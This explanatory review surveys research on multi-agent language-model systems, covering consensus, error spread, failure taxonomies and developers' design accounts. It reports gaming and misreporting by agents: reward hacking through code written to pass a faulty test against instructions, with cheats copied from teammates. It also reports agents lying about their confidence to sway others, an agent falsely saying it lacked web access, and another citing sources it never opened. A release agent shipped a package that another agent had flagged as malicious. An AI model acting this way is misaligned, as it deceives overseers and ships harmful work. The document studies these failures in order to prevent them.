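In the best version, software reads the confidence scores from the models' internal activations. With all seven agents connected, every agent ended with the right answer on all ten maths questions and all ten safety questions, although on average only one in seven had been right at the start.

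This doesn't contradict the classical bound, because the "faulty" agents were only weaker models answering as well as they could. The bound applies to faulty agents that may send anything, including false confidence scores. It is also about whether the honest agents agree, which is trivial when there is only one.

The experiment tests whether a group can pick out one good answer among seven. The group had a great deal of help, because the confidence scores came from a classifier trained on right and wrong answers. The classifier is in effect a verifier, so one right answer is enough if the classifier identifies it. Zheng and colleagues also chose the questions so that the stronger model would do well and the weaker one badly.

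The results were much less impressive when agents reported their own confidence. The fully connected group got nine of the ten maths questions right, but at least 65% of the "faulty" agents' first answers were already right. The group got only three of the safety questions right.

Lee and colleagues object that a faulty agent can lie about its confidence. An agent that claims to be completely certain will persuade every less confident neighbour in step 2, and its answer will have the highest average confidence in step 3. They tested this on the 2025 AIME maths contest, with four strong agents, two weaker ones and one liar, all connected to each other. The strong agents' accuracy fell from 78% to zero. On another contest, HMMT-25, the accuracy of four copies of GPT-5.6-sol fell from 100% to 10% when they were grouped with three liars.

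In Lee and colleagues' own protocol, each agent scores the answers it receives, ignoring the confidence the senders claim. It discards some of the answers it rates below its own, then revises its answer using the rest. On HMMT-25, this kept the strong agents at 93%, which is far better than 10% but still lower than they would have scored by ignoring the other agents' answers.

Listening helped more on MATH-500, where strong agents in a fully connected group improved from 68% to 72% and weak ones from 42% to 55%. The protocol still depends on the agents' ability to judge answers, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent may discard correct ones.

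The attack relies on agents reporting their own confidence. If an operator instead reads the confidence scores from the models' internals, an agent can't raise its score by claiming to be certain. But the operator then needs access to every model, and the agents have to trust the operator. Often, neither condition would hold when the agents run on different companies' machines.

### One mistake that reaches every agent

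A false claim can also spread without anyone promoting it, because agents reuse what they read. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this in much the same way as an infection. In each round, an agent picks up the claim from each neighbour that holds it with probability β, and an agent that already holds the claim drops it with probability δ. When few agents hold the claim, it tends to spread if

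β × ρ > δ

Here ρ is the spectral radius, a measure of how densely the agents are connected. If every agent reads the messages of k others, ρ is k. Suppose β is 10% and δ is 30%. If each agent reads five others, β × ρ is 0.5, which is above δ, so the claim spreads. If each reads only two, β × ρ is 0.2, which is below δ, so the claim dies out.

The condition is less useful for a one-way chain, where ρ is zero. It never predicts growth there, although an error can still travel from the first agent to the last. For the four network shapes that Xie and colleagues fitted, β was between 0.37 and 0.92, while δ was at most 0.025. The agents almost never dropped a claim they had adopted, so almost any error would spread in a network with loops.

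The researchers put an outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's instructions and counted the agents that relied on it. In five of six popular frameworks, every agent relied on it, even in some teams with reviewers. But an agent has some reason to trust a plausible notice in its instructions, so the result may show obedience as much as poor checking.

In teams where all messages pass through one central agent, an error that began with that agent reached every agent, while one that began with an ordinary worker reached 10% of agents in one framework and 16% in another. Checking what the central agent accepts should therefore prevent more damage than checking each worker's conclusions after the worker has passed them on.

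Xie and colleagues also report that later corrections leave more contaminated work. Correcting the error at step 2 left one round of it, and waiting until step 6 left 3.9 rounds. This follows almost by definition, because the measure counts the rounds before the correction.

Their remedy is a filter that splits each message into separate claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It sends contradictions back to the agent that wrote them and can look up evidence for uncertain claims. The filter kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

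### Predicting how far an error spreads

Xie and colleagues use one adoption rate for the whole system, but some agents pass on more errors than others. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure each agent separately. They run a workflow with and without a planted error and have another language model score how much the error changes what each agent reads and writes. From these scores, they estimate how much of an incoming error each agent passes on.

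The model then combines these estimates along the workflow. If one agent passes on 80% of an error and the next passes on 50% of what it receives, 40% reaches the end. If two agents feed a third, the model adds their contributions. The full model tracks four kinds of error, including false facts and irrelevant material, and allows one kind to cause another.

The predictions ranked the experimental conditions well by how strongly the final output responded to an error. Their rank correlation with the measured responses averaged 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a formula that related the initial error directly to the final output. The size of the response was harder to predict. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions were off by an average of 0.23, only slightly better than the direct formula's 0.25. The model predicts how much the output will change, not the chance that the answer will be wrong.

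In these experiments, accuracy also fell much more when an error reached all the agents that read the shared input (16 to 27 percentage points on average) than when it reached only one (2 to 4 points). The other agents could often make up for one agent's bad information, but not for an error in the material they all used.

The same measurements can help with repairs. Yu and colleagues disabled some agents' roles, which lowered accuracy from 32% to 17%. Restoring only the one agent their model picked brought accuracy back to 31%. Planted faults help with this kind of work because researchers know where the trouble started. *Aegis*, for example, is a collection of 9,533 runs with labelled faulty agents, built for research on tracing errors to their source.

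### Cheating that spreads

In the experiments described so far, researchers planted the fault. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that contact between agents can also cause faults in agents that would otherwise have behaved well. Reward hacking means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the work. The study ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents in total.

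Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so that every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Agents in teams could also read a record of their teammates' programs, which usually showed whether the system had accepted or rejected each one. These results come from several of the experiments, all with the model gpt-5.6-luna:

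| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work in the team's record | 4% |
| An accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, later reversed by an audit | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged | 34% |

The reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents that saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents copy cheats partly because they take acceptance as permission, which would explain why acceptance makes such a difference. The other reason Vaid suggests is that the record shows agents a method that passes the test, which would explain why a rejected cheat can still spread.

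Copying also removes the independence that voting needs. If three agents each cheat independently on 7% of tasks, all three cheat on the same task about 0.03% of the time. If two of them see the first one's work, and each has a 94% chance of copying a cheat that the verifier accepted, that rises to about 6%. A verifier that accepts one bad answer can therefore cause many more if other agents see its verdict.

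Some agents cheated without seeing an example. In teams whose record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the agents working alone with that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence.

Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the record showed a cheat without a verdict, compared with 82% if it showed the same cheat as accepted. More warnings helped when there was no verdict. With one cheater in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

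The cheating carried over to new problems within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Starting a new agent removed most of the effect, much as removing the history helped models that repeated their own earlier errors.

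Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, with one planted cheater per network. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2% of the time. In the later rounds, cheating neighbours weren't randomly assigned, so this comparison is weaker evidence of copying than the experiments that controlled what each agent saw. The spread of cheating depended heavily on the task. On one programming problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over the rounds, but on the other, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

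Models also differed in how they responded to cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the model version and the setting. About 80% of the agents in Vaid's study were copies of gpt-5.6-luna, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the exact percentages may not hold for other models or tasks.

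Vaid recommends that systems mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before then. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but Vaid hasn't tested this.

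## Observations of multi-agent systems in use

Researchers choose which mistakes to plant in fault-injection experiments, so finding the mistakes agents make on their own requires reading records of ordinary runs. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) read such records for seven frameworks for building teams of agents in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, and many later studies start from their list of failures.

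One of the frameworks was ChatDev, in which agents play roles in a software company, such as chief executive, programmer and reviewer. The annotators began with about 150 runs and no fixed categories. They described whatever went wrong and grouped similar problems until further runs revealed no new kinds of problem, which left them with 14 failure modes.

Several annotators then labelled the same runs separately. Their agreement was 0.88 on a scale called Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

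kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The annotators had discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions before they reached this figure, so it shows that trained people can apply the list consistently. A language model, OpenAI's o1, agreed with the human labels at 0.77 and made it practical to cover a full collection of 1,642 runs. These are the shares of all the failures found:

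| Category | What the agent does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44%) | Repeats steps it has already finished | 15.7% |
| | Doesn't recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Ignores the task's instructions | 11.8% |
| | Loses earlier parts of the conversation | 2.8% |
| | Steps outside its role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32%) | Acts differently from its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
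| | Doesn't ask when something is unclear | 6.8% |
| | Restarts the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholds information | 0.8% |
| Verification (24%) | Checks the work but gets the check wrong | 9.1% |
| | Skips the check or does only part of it | 8.2% |
| | Stops too early | 6.2% |

Only four of these modes clearly involve a second agent: not asking for clarification, restarting the conversation, ignoring another agent's input and withholding information. Together they make up about 12% of the failures. A single agent can also repeat steps or ignore instructions, so the table doesn't show that working in a team caused the other 88%. Labelling the failures of single agents on the same tasks would help to show which ones teamwork causes.

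The 24% for verification probably understates how much checking matters, since every wrong result got past whatever checks the system had. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same list to newer models and found that wrong verification separated failed runs from successful ones better than any other failure mode. With Gemini 3 Flash, it occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones, and with Kimi K2, in 83% and 43%. But this is partly true by definition, because an agent that checks a wrong answer and submits it has verified it wrongly.

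Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair ChatDev. The original solved 8 of 32 programming tasks (25.0%). Clearer role instructions raised this to 11 (34.4%), and a redesigned workflow, which kept sending work back until a senior agent approved it, raised it to 13 (40.6%). Even if the redesign solved every task the original had solved, five gains and no losses would happen by chance about 6% of the time. The redesigned team still failed on 19 tasks, so fixing the failures that the annotators had identified was far from enough.

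### How much the categories matter

The share of failures in each category depends heavily on what the annotators count. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes an earlier version of Cemri and colleagues' results, with 42% of failures in the first category, 37% in the second and 21% in the third. These differences are small compared with those between lists of failure types.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 824 logs and labelled errors in the messages that agents pass to each other. In 36.8% of cases the message contained something false or garbled, and in 29.1% it left out something the next agent needed. In 27.3% the two agents used a name or reference differently, and in 6.8% the work went to an agent without the right skills. Missing information is 29.1% here and withheld information is under 1% in the table above, but Lin and colleagues counted only errors at handoffs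 and included details that an agent left out by accident.

In a test of one remedy, a small model read each message before it reached the next agent and could ask one of the agents a short question, such as which unit a number was in. This raised accuracy by up to 4.69% on five benchmarks and added less than 10% to the time and cost. The gain is modest given that this type of error reportedly causes most failures, but the small model may have missed many of the errors.

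Language models judging the same run can also disagree about why it failed, as they sometimes did in *MAESTRO* (2026) when shown the same final response and correct answer. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) argues that each system needs its own list of failure types, drawn from its own records, because a general list can't cover the tools and roles specific to that system. On one benchmark, lists made this way matched experts' labels better than the benchmark's handwritten categories, although Cemri and colleagues' list also performed well.

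Most of these records come from benchmark tasks. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* also describes a catalogue of 63 documented incidents with deployed agents, including runaway loops, endless retries and exhausted budgets. These incidents resemble the two largest failure modes in the system design category, repeating steps and failing to stop when appropriate. However, the catalogue comes from work on token budgets, so it would naturally contain such incidents.

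### Do newer agents fail in the same ways?

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 tasks with teams of open models that debated their answers, and analysed 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer. They then had a model label 500 successful debates without giving it the outcomes. Of these, 91.2% also contained at least one error.

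| Type of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong view of the problem | 8% | 60% |
| Failing to recover from an error | 37% | 94% |

By these labels, debates with a reasoning error were no more likely to fail than debates without one. The outcome depended on whether the agents corrected the error before they agreed. The last row again partly describes failure itself, but agreeing too early does not, since agents can quickly agree on a right answer.

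Pitre and colleagues also changed one feature of the teams at a time. Increasing the team size from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures. Reasoning errors became less common, but the larger teams more often suppressed a correct minority answer. Letting agents look things up cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that require combining several facts, a far larger effect than any change to the team's structure. The models were mostly small, so stronger ones may recover more often.

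*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 2,500 runs with stronger models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. The agents worked for different people or companies, such as a buyer and a seller, and each had files that the others couldn't see. The researchers found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim.

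One agent said it had no web access because its browser tool was switched off, although it could have fetched pages with ordinary commands. The other agents accepted this, and none tried again. Another agent reported that four news outlets agreed, but it had opened none of them and was relying on quotations collected by a different agent. Agents that noticed a contradiction often did nothing about it. In one release task, a security agent flagged a software package as malicious and the release agent shipped it anyway.

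Agents also often failed to ask for what they needed. Whether they contacted a colleague depended mostly on whether the task specified which colleague had the missing document. Some lead agents reported that files were "not provided" when another agent in the directory had them.

Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that, without checks built into the system, a team is only as reliable as its least reliable member. By the chain formula, it can be even less reliable when every member's contribution has to be right. The checks that worked were automatic, such as a program that compared two sets of numbers and blocked the release when they differed.

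The researchers designed these scenarios to produce different kinds of failure and relied largely on automatic labelling, so they make no claims about how often each kind occurs. Agents inside one company may have more reason to trust each other than a buyer has to trust a seller, but they would have the same reasons to check each other's work for honest mistakes.

### Two developers' accounts

In June 2025, two companies that build agents published conflicting advice within days of each other. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes the system behind Claude's Research feature. A lead agent breaks a question into parts, several subagents search at the same time, and the lead agent combines what they find.

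A Claude Opus 4 agent leading Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test. Early versions of the system sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question or searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. Subagents with vague instructions repeated each other's searches. Human testers noticed that the agents preferred websites written to rank highly in search engines over better but more obscure sources. Because the agents shared this error, adding more subagents wouldn't have revealed it.

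The best-known figure from the post is that the system uses about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, also quotes the figure for one agent, which uses about four times as many tokens as a chat. The system therefore uses a little under four times as many tokens as one agent.

According to ZenML's *Building production multi-agent research systems with Claude*, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. Without a comparison to a single agent on the same token budget, we can't tell how much of the 90.2% gain came from dividing the work. A single agent might not have used four times the tokens well, because its context would have filled up with search results. If so, separate contexts give the team an advantage, though this advantage shrinks as models get better at summarising their own history.

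Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued against teams of agents in a post titled "Don't Build Multi-Agents". According to the summary *Cognition / Devin*, the post's two principles are that each agent should see the full record of what the others have done, and that every action contains unstated decisions.

The post's example is a copy of the game Flappy Bird. The subagent assigned the background produces scenery in the style of Super Mario, and the one assigned the bird builds one that doesn't look or move like the bird in the game. A third agent then has to combine the mismatched pieces. In an interview for jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Cognition's co-founder Walden Yan describes the same problem in ordinary code, where parallel agents choose different styles and write the same function twice.

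Such clashes can happen even when no agent makes a mistake. If four agents each choose at random between two acceptable ways of storing dates, without seeing each other's choices, all four will match only one time in eight. Replicas and votes within each part wouldn't help, because each part may be fine by itself. A written rule about dates would prevent the clash if the designer had thought of it beforehand.

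### Reading and writing

The two posts disagree less than their titles suggest. LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* points out that reading is easier to divide than writing, and that Anthropic's system mainly divides the reading. If two subagents return conflicting facts, the lead agent can compare them or search again, but if two agents write conflicting code, someone has to rewrite one piece and perhaps everything built on it. Anthropic's system leaves the final synthesis to one agent, and according to ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System*, Anthropic considered the system less suitable for tightly connected work such as coding.

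Dividing reading among subagents also carries some risk, because one subagent may leave out something that only another could recognize as important. This should be rare when the questions are separate, such as market trends in Asia and in Europe.

Anthropic's later guide for customers, *Building multi-agent systems*, is more cautious. It warns that some teams spent months building elaborate systems, then found that a better prompt for one agent worked as well. It estimates that multi-agent systems use three to ten times more tokens than a single agent. In one experiment, agents acting as planner, programmer, tester and reviewer spent more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.

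The guide recommends dividing work by the information it requires. An agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because it already has the context for its choices. This avoids a handoff, but the tests may share the code's mistakes. The guide therefore recommends a separate verifier that is given the requirements and runs the finished program without needing its history. Such verifiers often approve the work after running one or two tests that pass, so the guide says the prompt should require the complete test suite.

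Both companies sell agents, so they have a commercial interest in what their accounts conclude. Anthropic earns more when customers use more tokens, and Cognition's 2025 argument favoured the kind of product it was selling. The accounts also aren't fully independent, since Cognition builds on Claude models and appears as a customer on Anthropic's website. Advice that goes against a company's own interest, such as Anthropic's warning that most customers should start with one agent, deserves more weight than the 90.2% figure, which comes from a system, test and comparison that Anthropic designed itself.

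### Large teams in 2026

Ten months after its first post, Cognition reported that "a narrower class" of multi-agent systems works, in which several agents contribute ideas or criticism but only one does the writing. Its clearest example is a reviewer. According to ZenML's *Multi-agent systems in production code generation and review at scale*, Cognition's review agent finds an average of two bugs in each proposed code change, and 58% of them are severe. If so, whoever wrote and tested the code missed an average of more than one severe bug per change. The reviewer is evidently useful, but its rate of false acceptance can't be calculated from the number of bugs it caught.

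Cognition also runs larger teams on tasks that last up to a week. Its *Devin Can Now Manage a Team of Devins* describes a coordinating agent that divides a job among several others, each on its own virtual machine. These agents do write in parallel, but on separate pieces. Each tests its own changes before reporting back, and the coordinator then resolves conflicts between the changes. Testing each piece separately can't show that two pieces make different assumptions, so the coordinator or later tests of the whole program have to catch those errors. ZenML reports that agents are still poor at delegating and communicating with each other, which is where such errors would start.

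The largest team, of about 950 Claude agents, worked in biology. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that the agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the new system's function was still unknown in early October.

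Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them.

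The two groups' agreement is good evidence that the pattern in the DNA is real if they worked independently, and weaker evidence if somebody pointed the agents towards it, though other biologists can still examine the sequences. Either way, finding out what the enzymes do requires laboratory experiments, and having more agents read databases cannot replace them.

The dispute also affects what the search shows about large teams. Searching a database is a reading task that divides easily, and 950 agents may simply have covered it faster than one could. They would also have produced false leads. If biologists chose the search area and threw out the false leads, the agents mainly supplied candidates for people to check. If the agents did both, they also did the checking, which agents in the other studies most often got wrong.
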